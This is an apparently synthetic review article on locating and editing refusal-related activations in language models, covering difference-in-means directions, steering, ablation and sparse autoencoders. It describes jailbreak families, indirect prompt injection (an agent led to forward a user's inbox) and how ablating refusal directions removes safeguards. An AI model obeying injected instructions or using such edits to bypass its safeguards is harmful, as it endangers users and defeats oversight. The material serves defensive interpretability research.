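# Locating and editing the internal features that jailbreaks and prompt injections exploit

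## Prompt attacks and the internal activations they change

A prompt attack is text that makes a large language model do something its developer trained it not to do, or something its user never asked for. The model processes the attack like any other prompt, so the attack needs no bug in the surrounding software. It changes the model's activations, the numbers computed inside the model, as well as its output. Since 2023 researchers have tried to find which activations matter and edit them while the model runs, so that it refuses again or ignores the planted instruction. The value of such an edit depends on whether it also works on attacks other than those used to find it, and on how much it reduces the model's usefulness for ordinary tasks.

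### What happens inside the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and ends with a probability for every possible next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the running vector for each token as a residual stream. Every layer reads from this stream and adds its result back into it. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a small network called an MLP then works on each token's vector separately. For the token at position i, one layer does this:

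x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of overwriting it, so information stays there unless a later layer removes it. A vector that a researcher adds at a middle layer therefore reaches all later layers. For each token, the stream holds a vector of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. From here on, "activation" means the vector for one token at one layer.

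A model first learns to continue text. Developers then fine-tune it to follow instructions but refuse harmful ones, either by showing it good replies or by rewarding the replies that raters prefer. This fine-tuning changes the model's weights and adds no separate filter, so the choice between helping and refusing must be represented somewhere in the activations. A good place to look is the end of the prompt, where the chat template puts a few tokens between the last word of the request and the first word of the reply. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, read activations at those tokens. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, read sparse features at the token just before the reply, which they treat as the model's "decision state".

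### Jailbreaks and injected instructions

In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt to get harmful help that the developer trained the model to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by hiding instructions in a web page or email. An agent (a model that can browse, read files or call other tools) opens the page or email and carries out the instructions. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a page that contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's inbox.

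Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) discuss jailbreaks and prompt injections together in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*. One weakness they list is that the input has no robust privilege levels, because the developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's web page all arrive as tokens. Still, the two attacks probably call for different internal signals. Forwarding an email is not harmful in itself, so a model that refuses every harmful request might still do it when an injected instruction says to. For prompt injections, the signal that matters is who gave the instruction.

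Jailbreaks fall into a few families. A persona wrapper puts the request inside a role-play about a character without rules. An optimised suffix is a near-nonsense string that a search algorithm selects to make compliance more likely. A forced opening tells the model to start its answer with words of agreement, after which a refusal would read oddly. Persuasive rewriting restates the request with appeals to evidence, authority or expert endorsement. Code obfuscation splits the request up or encodes it as part of a program, so that the words that would reveal its purpose never appear together.

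Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, sort jailbreaks by whether they change the request. Wrapper attacks, such as personas, suffixes and forced openings, leave the request intact inside a larger template. Rewriting attacks change the request itself. Researchers can compare the activations of the same request tokens with and without a wrapper attack, but they can't do this for a rewriting attack because the tokens no longer match.

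An early experiment suggested that the attacks do not work by making a harmful request look harmless to the model. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) used 64 harmful and 64 benign instructions to find a direction in the activations of Vicuna-13B that separated the two groups and classified new instructions with over 90% accuracy. When they attacked the model, its refusal rate on harmful instructions fell from 99% to 65% with a forced opening and to 16% with an optimised suffix, but the direction still separated harmful from harmless instructions with over 90% accuracy.

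That result comes from one model and two attack strings, both of which add text around the harmful request but leave its words visible, so it is weak evidence about attacks that rewrite the request. But it led later work to distinguish a harmfulness direction, which tracks whether the model represents a request as harmful, from a refusal direction, which changes the chance of refusal when added or removed.

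### Directions, steering and ablation

All of this rests on the idea that models store many concepts as directions in activation space: the further an activation points along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present. The simplest way to find one is the difference in means. Run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average the activations of each set at a chosen layer and token, and subtract:

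d = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Dividing d by its length gives the unit vector r. The method needs little data. Arditi and colleagues used 128 prompts of each kind to compute candidates at every layer and template position, and another 32 of each to pick the best one. Joad and colleagues used 32 per class.

The direction captures everything that differs on average between the two sets, including topic and tone. Harmful and harmless prompts also differ in whether the model refuses them, so a direction computed from that contrast mixes harmfulness with refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) contrasts prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not. The resulting direction is closer to refusal itself but will still include a good deal of harmfulness.

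With a direction in hand there are two basic edits. Steering adds a multiple of a vector v to the activation h:

h′ = h + αv

Ablation removes whatever the activation has along r, where h·r is the dot product, the amount of r in h:

h′ = h − (h·r)r

Neither edit changes the weights. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and activations averaged (3, 1) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference in means is (2, 0), so the unit vector r is (1, 0). A new prompt produces the activation h = (2.5, 2). Steering it along r with α = 2 gives (4.5, 2). Ablating r gives (0, 2), because h·r is 2.5 and the edit subtracts 2.5r. Both edits leave the second number unchanged.

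Both edits overshoot, though. The steered activation lies well past the harmful average of 3, and ablation sets the harmful prompt's reading to zero, below the harmless average of 1. Ordinary harmless prompts may seldom produce a reading of zero, so the ablated activation is not a typical harmless one. Subtracting 1.5 here instead of 2.5 would bring the reading to the harmless average.

The strength α is also hard to interpret without knowing the model. Using directions of length one, Joad and colleagues settled on α = 100 for a Gemma model and 2.5 for a Llama model. Arditi and colleagues steer at a single layer but ablate at every layer and token, since otherwise a later layer could add the direction back. Zou and colleagues also used a conditional version of steering, h′ = h + sign(h·v)v, which can push different prompts in opposite directions because it moves each activation further towards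 the side it is already on.

### Why features overlap, and what a sparse autoencoder does about it

In the example, the edits left the second number unchanged because its axis is at right angles to r. In real models, the directions of other concepts are rarely at right angles to r, so an edit aimed at harm can also change them. Suppose an unrelated concept has the direction (0.6, 0.8), also of length one. The activation (2.5, 2) has a component of 3.1 along that direction before any edit, 4.3 after the steering above, and 1.6 after the ablation.

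Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed why a network might store features in overlapping directions. They trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, arranged as the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) gives the general rule that two features interfere whenever the dot product of their directions is not zero.

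The network can tolerate interference because rare features are seldom active at the same time, and sharing space lets it represent many more features. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Elhage and Hume's team cautioned that it is very unclear how much carries over from toy networks to real ones. Single neurons in language models do respond to unrelated kinds of text, as one would expect if features share space. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

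A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the packing. It is a separate small network that researchers train on a model's activations, and it rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions out of a very large stock. It has an encoding step and a decoding step:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z is a much longer list than h, and σ is a function that sets most of its entries to zero (the simplest choice, ReLU, zeroes the negative ones). Each entry of z is one SAE feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction in activation space. The part the SAE fails to reproduce is the reconstruction error:

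e = h − ĥ

Training minimises the squared size of the error e plus a penalty on the total activity in z. A heavier penalty makes the list of active features shorter and easier to read, but it also increases the error.

An example SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Its encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction, adds biases of −3, −3 and −0.1, and applies ReLU. Its decoder has no bias. For the earlier activation (2.5, 2), the dot products are 2.5, 2 and 3.1, so z = (0, 0, 3) and only the third feature is active. Decoding gives ĥ = 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4), and the error is e = (0.7, −0.4).

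This reconstruction is good by the usual measure, since the error's squared length is only about 6% of the activation's. But the activation's component along the harm direction (1, 0) is 2.5, and 0.7 of that is in the error, while the feature for that direction is zero. The error matters for safety because anyone who monitors or edits only the features misses that 0.7.

An edit can either keep or discard the SAE's reconstruction error e. Assogba and colleagues change selected features, decode, and then add e back. Raising a feature with direction dᵢ by α therefore gives (ĥ + αdᵢ) + e = h + αdᵢ, which is the same as plain steering. This edit uses the SAE only to choose the direction and does not need it at run time. When Joad and colleagues ablate features, they replace the original vector with the decoded one, which removes the error along with the targeted features.

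### How researchers score attacks and defences

The attack success rate is the share of attack prompts that obtain the harmful response or, for an agent, the harmful action. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Utility is a looser term for how well the model still does ordinary work. Assogba and colleagues compute it as the mean of MMLU (a test of knowledge and problem solving), IFEval (a test of following instructions) and a fluency rating. They also sensibly limit how far each score may fall, because an average can hide a large drop in one of them. The measures belong together because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but an over-refusal rate of 100%.

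There are too many replies for people to read, so researchers automate the judgement of whether each one is harmful. A crude method searches for stock refusal phrases, such as apologies, but it misclassifies replies that apologise and then help, and it counts gibberish as compliance. Researchers therefore use another language model to classify the replies. Arditi and colleagues used phrase matching alongside Llama Guard 2, a model that labels text safe or unsafe. Joad and colleagues used the WildGuard classifier to decide whether a reply was a refusal, and compared its labels with human ones.

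Assogba and colleagues used the two StrongREJECT evaluators. One is a general model (GPT-4o-mini) that follows a written rubric, and the other is a small model fine-tuned to give matching scores. Their safety score is one minus the mean of the two evaluators' scores. This differs from one minus the attack success rate, because a mean harm score of 0.2 could come from one complete success in five attempts or from five replies that each helped a little.

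The mix of test prompts matters as much as the judge. Joad and colleagues built a set of 200 prompts in which the unedited model gets exactly half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones right. This makes it easy to see whether an edit improves or worsens the model's handling of each type, but the 50% starting rates reflect how the prompts were chosen and don't measure how the model behaves in use.

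### Where the methods came from

Before 2023, researchers were already steering frozen models by adding vectors to their activations. Subramani and colleagues (2022), for example, ran a separate optimisation to find each vector. In August 2023, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, by Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, introduced activation addition, which needs no optimisation. They ran a model on a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, scaled the result and added it at one layer while the model processed a new prompt. With a wedding vector added at the best layer, GPT-2-XL used wedding words in over 90% of its continuations, compared with about 2% without it.

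Two months later, Zou and colleagues named the wider programme representation engineering and split it into reading (finding where a concept is represented) and control (changing that representation). *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, keeps the same division. The 2023 paper also explained what different experiments can show. Predicting a concept from activations shows only correlation. Stimulating or suppressing the associated activity tests whether it causes the behaviour, removing it tests whether the behaviour needs it, and restoring it after removal tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. The team warned that a direction that works for reading may not work for control.

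Sparse autoencoders arrived at about the same time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* applied them to language models in September 2023, and Bricken and colleagues applied them to a one-layer model in October. It was unclear whether they would work on large models. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then one of Anthropic's production models, and reported the results in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never fired over a sample of ten million tokens.

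Outside researchers can now get SAEs without training their own. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) provides them for every layer of the Gemma 3 models. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), these models range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

The work on refusal grew out of the first of these two lines. In June 2024, Arditi and colleagues applied difference in means, steering and ablation to 13 open chat models, and reported that a single direction in each model controls whether it refuses. The formulas have barely changed since, and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, from November 2026, still uses all three methods.

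## Experiments that add or remove a refusal direction

### One direction in 13 models

Arditi and colleagues tested the effects of removing and adding a refusal direction in 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they chose the difference-in-means candidate that best stopped refusals of harmful validation prompts when removed and caused refusals of harmless ones when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

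They ablated the chosen direction while each model responded to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The unedited models refused nearly all of them, but without the direction they mostly stopped refusing and gave unsafe answers. They also added the direction while the models responded to 100 harmless requests from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the models began to refuse. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

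Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, but their experiments show less than those words suggest. Ablation, their evidence for necessity, shows that refusal depends on this direction, though it may depend on others too. Addition, their evidence for sufficiency, shows that a push along the direction can cause a refusal, but a harmful request might normally cause one by another route. The team also chose each direction because it passed these tests on validation prompts, so the results show that at least one such direction exists in each model. They call the paper an "existence proof" and leave open whether the direction represents refusal, harm or danger.

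The claim that refusal requires this direction has exceptions in the paper's results. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, Llama 2 7B without the direction gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests when it had no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), but to only 22.6% with its default one. For the 70B version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Qwen 7B's rate hardly changed. Llama 2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further checks suggested that its wording did not fully explain the difference. Something else in Llama 2 can apparently keep it refusing after the direction is removed.

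Removing the direction had small side effects. In the largest model of each family, it changed scores on MMLU, ARC (science questions) and GSM8K (school maths problems) by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. The team says this is because the test's questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

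Arditi and colleagues also tested how a jailbreak affects the refusal direction. They ran Qwen 1.8B on 128 harmful instructions unchanged, with an optimised jailbreak suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The activation at the last token lay strongly along the refusal direction in the unchanged and random-suffix runs, but with the optimised suffix it resembled the activation for a harmless instruction. The optimised suffix also shifted the attention of the eight attention heads (units within the attention layers) that contribute most to the direction from the request to the suffix. The suffix therefore suppressed the refusal direction through the prompt, roughly as ablation does directly, though the experiment covered only one suffix in one small model.

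### Looking for other directions

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) used gradient descent to look for refusal directions that averaging would miss. The search optimised vectors to control refusal when added or ablated, with a penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless prompts. Ablating these directions lowered TruthfulQA scores less than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 unedited, 52.8 with the difference-in-means direction ablated, and 56.7 with the optimised one ablated. Across seven models, the optimised directions reduced the drop in score by 40% on average, which suggests that the difference in means includes a good deal besides refusal.

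They then searched for whole regions of directions, which they call concept cones. Take N unit vectors b₁, …, b_N at right angles to one another. The cone is every combination of them with no negative coefficients:

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

If b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (1, −0.5), because the second coefficient is negative. It is a refusal cone if, for every direction in it, adding more of that direction makes refusal more likely, and ablating it stops the model from refusing harmful requests without disturbing its responses to harmless ones. The coefficients can't be negative because a negative one would push against refusal along one vector while the others pushed towards it.

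To check the cones, the team sampled 256 directions from each and ablated them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested. But as they added dimensions, more of the sampled directions worked badly, and this happened sooner in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped markedly beyond four dimensions. Large models plausibly support more dimensions because their activations are larger, with 5,120 numbers in Qwen 2.5 14B and 1,536 in the 1.5B version. Since the decline is gradual, a five-dimensional cone does not mean that a model has five refusal mechanisms.

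Two perpendicular directions might still affect the same mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this by finding a refusal direction r perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction v. Ablating v from the activation h leaves h·r unchanged at that point in the model, because r·v = 0. But later layers compute their results from the altered activation, and in those layers the activation aligned less with r. Ablating r likewise reduced alignment with v in later layers.

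They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. It uses cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by their lengths, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two directions r and v are independent if, at every layer,

cos(h, r) = cos(h with v ablated, r)

and the same holds with r and v exchanged. The team added a penalty for breaking this condition and still found several refusal directions in each model, each weaker than the last but clearly better than a random vector. In Gemma 2 2B, every further direction they ablated together with the others made the model refuse less, and four or more of them beat the difference in means. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain. This is their best evidence for more than one mechanism, because extra handles on a single mechanism should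 add little.

They also trained suffixes to suppress one of the independent directions, and these suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time. A prompt can therefore affect that direction, but this doesn't show that ordinary jailbreaks do. The search is also somewhat circular, because the answers and refusals used as training targets came from models steered or ablated along the difference-in-means direction. All the new directions therefore learned to reproduce its effects. The team acknowledges that using the same targets throughout may have hidden more distinct mechanisms.

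Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that reliably controls a behaviour. Each extra direction up to that number should improve both steering and ablation, and any beyond it should add almost nothing. They compared sets of one, two, three and five directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, and counted an edit as successful only if the reply was also coherent. One direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests, although more than one direction worked. Three extraction methods gave distinct directions that worked about equally well, which fits both the 2024 result and the cones.

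Refusals of harmless requests behaved differently. When Wang and colleagues instructed the models to refuse everything, even five directions did not reliably control the resulting refusals. Directions from the harmful-request contrast did not fully cover them either. The extraction method may explain part of the difference, because the team extracted the safety directions from prompts and the general refusal directions from prompts followed by a written reply. Five directions chosen another way might control these refusals better.

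### Refusals for different reasons

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. Joad and colleagues took 11 kinds of refusal from four benchmarks and computed a difference in means for each. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crime and unqualified professional advice. The other five cover requests for something the model can't do, requests that treat it as a person, incomplete requests, indeterminate requests, and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

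In Gemma 2 9B, refusal directions computed from different kinds of prompts typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, but the values ranged from 0.92 between hate speech and crime to −0.06 between incomplete requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Sampling noise can't explain the differences, since directions computed from different prompts of the same kind had average similarities above 0.95. Topic doesn't explain them well either. The team rewrote safety prompts to keep their subject but ask for something beyond the model's abilities, and the direction computed from the rewritten prompts raised the number of refusals citing inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. This control worked only in part, since rewriting safety prompts as incomplete requests had no such effect.

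Steering made the 11 directions look much more alike. At the highest strength, each one made Gemma refuse 92% to 100% of harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of harmless ones. This is weak evidence that the directions are alike, because differences are hard to see when a model refuses nearly everything. Moderate strengths are more informative. At α = 30, the crime direction produced 98% refusal and 66% over-refusal. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person needed α = 60 to produce about the same result, 100% and 66%. The directions need different strengths but lead to much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. There are exceptions, such as the direction for incomplete requests, which had almost no effect at the strength reported for Qwen 7B.

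The choice of direction changed the reason the model gave for refusing. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, Gemma's refusals of 25 harmful prompts all cited its limits as an AI. With the direction for incomplete requests, Gemma treated 76% of the harmful prompts as unclear. Llama and Qwen were less consistent, and with the first direction they most often gave ordinary safety refusals. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a similar pattern for refusals due to missing knowledge and refusals due to harm. The directions for both kinds of refusal raised refusal rates, most in Llama and least in Gemma, and each affected the stated reason.

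Ablation separated the kinds more sharply. Joad and colleagues removed one safety direction and measured how many of 47 non-compliant prompts of each kind the model still refused:

| Kind of request | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Help with crime | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Treats the model as a person | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
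| Indeterminate | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Incomplete | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

The Gemma column is the most reliable because the team chose prompts that the unedited Gemma had refused. They reused these prompts for the other two models, which may have refused fewer of them before editing. Removing the safety direction from Gemma ended almost all refusals of hate speech and crime, but roughly a third to a half of the refusals unrelated to safety remained.

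Results also depended heavily on which prompts were used to build the direction. On a pool of requests that Gemma normally refuses, none of the 11 separate directions removed more than about 14% of refusals, and most removed under 5%. Directions built from all 11 kinds together removed an average of 46% of refusals in Gemma, 38% in Llama and 35% in Qwen 7B over five random draws. The averages rose to 79%, 66% and 51% when the draws included only short questions that the model bluntly refused.

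The main results table gives higher figures of 81%, 70% and 87% for the mixed direction. These match each model's best result in the appendix, and Qwen's 87% matches the result for a set drawn from a single benchmark, not a mixture. A shared component clearly exists, but the averages are a fairer guide to how well an edit transfers. Even the averages don't measure transfer to an unseen kind of refusal, because the mixed directions were built from examples of all 11 kinds.

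### Shared and specialised features

Joad and colleagues used existing SAEs for Gemma and Llama to find out what the directions have in common. They scored each feature by how much more often it was active on prompts the model rightly refused than on harmless prompts it answered. A feature active on 30 of 32 refused prompts and 4 of 32 answered ones would score 0.94 − 0.13 = 0.81.

Averaging the directions of the ten highest-scoring features gave a vector that worked much like the original directions. In Gemma, at the highest strength, it produced refusal rates of 71% to 100% and over-refusal rates of 65% to 100%, depending on the kind of refusal. Random sets of features had much weaker effects. The team also rebuilt each activation-space direction from its refusal features, and the average similarity to the original was between 0.85 and 0.97.

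The features overlapped far more than the directions did. For each kind of refusal, the team listed the 1,000 highest-scoring of the SAE's 16,384 features at each of three layers of Gemma. Any two lists for the same layer shared between 731 and 977 features. The team describes this as a shared core plus a tail of features specific to one or a few kinds of refusal. The tail includes features for harassment, instructions for crimes, requests to draw pictures and requests to transcribe audio.

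The size of the core is uncertain. The paper gives 878 to 893 features common to all 11 lists, but a set common to every list can't be larger than the smallest overlap between two of them. This count and the pairwise counts therefore can't both be right. Lists of 1,000 may also be too long. An SAE activates few features at any one token, so the lower parts of the lists could be filled with features that hardly distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. The steering result doesn't have this problem because it used only ten features per kind.

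It is also unclear what a shared feature represents. GPT-4 labelled the features from the prompts that activated them most. It gave one feature a label about writing harmful public messages when the prompts came from all the benchmarks, and a label about unsupported media when they came from the set on missing abilities. The feature might represent something common to both, such as a request the model should not simply carry out. The team read the features just before the reply, where one would expect signals about refusing in general. Features at earlier tokens might differ more between the kinds of refusal.

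### Forced answer openings

Forcing a model to begin its response with set words is useful for studying refusal because the model processes the prompt first, so the prompt's activations are identical with and without the attack. Any change in behaviour must therefore arise during the response. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found that a short affirmative opening cut Qwen 2.5 1.5B's refusal of harmful prompts from 100% to 3%.

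Kwon then looked for a direction that tracks the decision to refuse rather than the harmfulness of the request. With a weaker opening, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful prompts and answered the other 29. Subtracting one group's average activations from the other's gave a direction almost perpendicular to the one for harm. Kwon measured how well it predicted the decision by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one (0.5 is chance). The AUC was 0.648 at a middle layer and at most 0.727 across all the layers and early response tokens that Kwon tried. A probe trained on the complete activations reached about 0.85.

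Kwon takes this as evidence that many directions carry the decision. The comparison doesn't quite establish that, because a linear probe also reads a single direction, by computing one weighted sum of the activation's numbers. It does show that subtracting averages found a poor direction. Better evidence comes from compressing the activations to their main directions of variation. Three of these gave an AUC of 0.74, and it took about 30 to reach 0.84, so the information is spread out, though 70 prompts are few for such an estimate. The full probe's advantage held across four Qwen models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters but not in SmolLM2 1.7B, where the single direction scored 0.829 and the full probe 0.805.

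Steering along the refused-versus-answered direction did not restore refusal under the strong attack. At the layer where the direction best predicted whether the model would refuse, refusal stayed at 0% at every steering strength, and at a middle layer it never exceeded 7%. A direction can evidently predict a decision without controlling it, as Zou and colleagues had warned.

Another vector worked much better. Kwon averaged the early response activations in normal runs, where the model refused, and in attacked runs, where it complied. Adding the difference between these averages to the early part of new attacked responses restored refusal on 74% of 100 held-out prompts, compared with 0% for random vectors of the same length. In a later run, it raised refusal of harmless prompts only from 12% to 18%. Since the difference is a single vector, the result more naturally suggests that one direction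 can restore refusal if it comes from a strong enough contrast, even though the direction from the 70 borderline prompts could not. Kwon instead attributes the success to restoring the model's full refusal state rather than a single direction.

The test used new prompts but the same attack, since the vector came from the forced opening that it later reversed. The result is encouraging for an edit fitted to one attack, but it provides no evidence yet about how the edit would handle attacks that use a persona or rewrite the request.

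### How one line can control a distributed computation

Many parts of a model can contribute to refusal even when a single direction controls it. Suppose a model's activations have three numbers. The first two rise when a request looks harmful in two different ways, and the third rises when the request is beyond the model's abilities. The model refuses whenever the numbers add up to more than 1.5. Harmless requests give (0, 0, 0), harmful ones (2, 2, 0) and impossible ones (0, 0, 2). The difference in means between harmful and harmless requests has the unit vector r = (0.71, 0.71, 0). Five edits then turn out as follows:

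| Edit | New activation | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2r to a harmless request | (1.41, 1.41, 0) | 2.83 | Refuses |
| Add 2 to the third number of a harmless request | (0, 0, 2) | 2 | Refuses |
| Ablate r from a harmful request | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | Answers |
| Set only the first number of a harmful request to zero | (0, 2, 0) | 2 | Refuses |
| Ablate r from an impossible request | (0, 0, 2) | 2 | Refuses |

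This small model reproduces much of what the experiments found. Adding either of two perpendicular directions causes refusal. Removing the difference in means switches off safety refusals because it captures both harm signals, while removing either signal alone has no effect. Refusals of impossible requests remain. The fourth row also resembles Kwon's finding that switching off any one of the 336 attention heads in Qwen 2.5 1.5B left its refusals intact.

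The example also shows why steering transfers between directions more easily than ablation does. Let w = (1, 1, 1), so the total is w·h. Adding αr raises the total by α(w·r). Any direction with a positive w·r will therefore cause refusal if α is large enough, even if the request has no component along r. Ablating r lowers the total by (h·r)(w·r), which is large only if the request already has a large component along r.

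*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) traces how an edit affects the many later layers of a real model. The researchers obtained refusal vectors by difference in means and by two kinds of training. The vectors pointed in rather different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42. To find the connections between model components that carry each vector's effect, the researchers kept the steered values on some connections, reset all the others to their unsteered values, and measured how much of the effect on the next token remained.

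About 10% of the connections (900 out of 8,790 in Gemma 2 2B) were enough to preserve 85% of the steering effect. Random sets twice as large preserved less than 10%. The sets for different vectors overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and a set found with one vector also carried most of the effect of another. Different vectors therefore feed into largely the same later computation. That computation is still distributed across hundreds of connections, and the connections that carry steering may not be the ones that produce an ordinary refusal.

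Cheng and colleagues also found that refusal vectors work mainly by changing what information attention layers copy from earlier tokens, rather than which tokens they copy from. When the team kept the choice of tokens as it was without steering, steering lost only 8.83% of its effect on average. In the Qwen 1.8B experiment, by contrast, an optimised suffix moved attention away from the harmful request. Adding a refusal vector might compensate for this shift without reversing it, so a strength that works against one attack may not work against another.

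### Models that reason before they answer

Most of these experiments used small models that answer immediately. A reasoning model first writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, and reads it while composing the answer, so the reasoning can also lead it to refuse. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that no single direction removed refusal in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model. A direction taken from the end of the prompt turned only 4% of held-out refusals into coherent answers, and one taken from the last token of the reasoning turned none. A direction averaged over the whole chain of thought removed 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent.

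*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) tests the effect of the written reasoning separately, on 100 harmful instructions that the models normally refuse. Steering worked less well when the original chain of thought was kept than when the model could rewrite it under steering. In the reverse test, a compliant chain of thought written under steering still influenced whether the model refused after the steering was switched off. The model's activations and its written reasoning can each partly maintain a refusal when the other is changed, so an edit that begins only after the model has finished reasoning has to counteract the text already written.

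## Comparisons of activations across different attacks

Many directions can switch refusal on, but that doesn't show how attacks switch it off. If all jailbreaks make roughly the same change to a model's activations, an edit that reverses the change for one attack should work on the others. Otherwise, a defence may need several edits, and a new attack could get past all of them. Researchers who compared attacks directly have reached nearly opposite conclusions, partly because they ran different tests.

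### Steering with a vector from another attack

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared 25 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests in four chat models: Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen 1.5 14B and MPT 7B. The types included personas, forced openings, optimised suffixes, requests split into pieces and demands for an odd writing style. They computed a jailbreak vector for each of the 12 to 14 types that worked best on each model. To do this, they ran each request with and without the attack, recorded the activation at a middle layer at the end of the instruction, subtracted the plain activation from the attacked one, and averaged the differences across requests. Both versions contain the same request, so the subtraction removes most of the request's topic and leaves the effect of the attack, along with the attack's style and length.

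Within each model, every pair of vectors had a positive cosine similarity, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. The activation differences still formed a clear group for each attack type, even for an attack whose optimised suffix differed for every request.

The main test was whether subtracting one attack's vector could stop another type of attack from succeeding. The team took 20 successful attacks of each type, so the starting success rate was 100%, and subtracted a vector at every token while the model responded. Averaged over the attack types, success fell to between 0% and 14%, depending on the model and the vector. In Qwen, the average was at most 0.5% for every vector. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left average success at 57% to 71%. This comparison probably understates the jailbreak vectors' advantage, because some of the random vector's reductions came from broken output.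 On one attack, it made Vicuna 13B return only a line break.

Some vectors worked less well against particular attacks than on average. In MPT, 55% of the odd-style attacks still succeeded when the vector came from an attack that asks for an encyclopaedia article. Adding the vectors to plain harmful requests had the opposite effect, and the models gave harmful answers to between 27% and 93% of the test requests, compared with at most 19% for the random vector. The vectors therefore affect whether a model complies, rather than only representing an attack's style.

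In the main experiments, however, Ball and colleagues applied these vectors only to harmful requests, so a vector that made the model refuse everything would get a perfect score on the transfer test. They reported no over-refusal rate or benchmark score for the vectors, noting only that answers sometimes became repetitive. They used harmless questions only to find a harmfulness direction and confirm that adding it causes refusals.

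When Ball and colleagues published their paper at the EACL conference in 2026, they kept their cautious conclusion that diverse jailbreaks may exploit a common internal mechanism.

### Predicting success on an unseen attack

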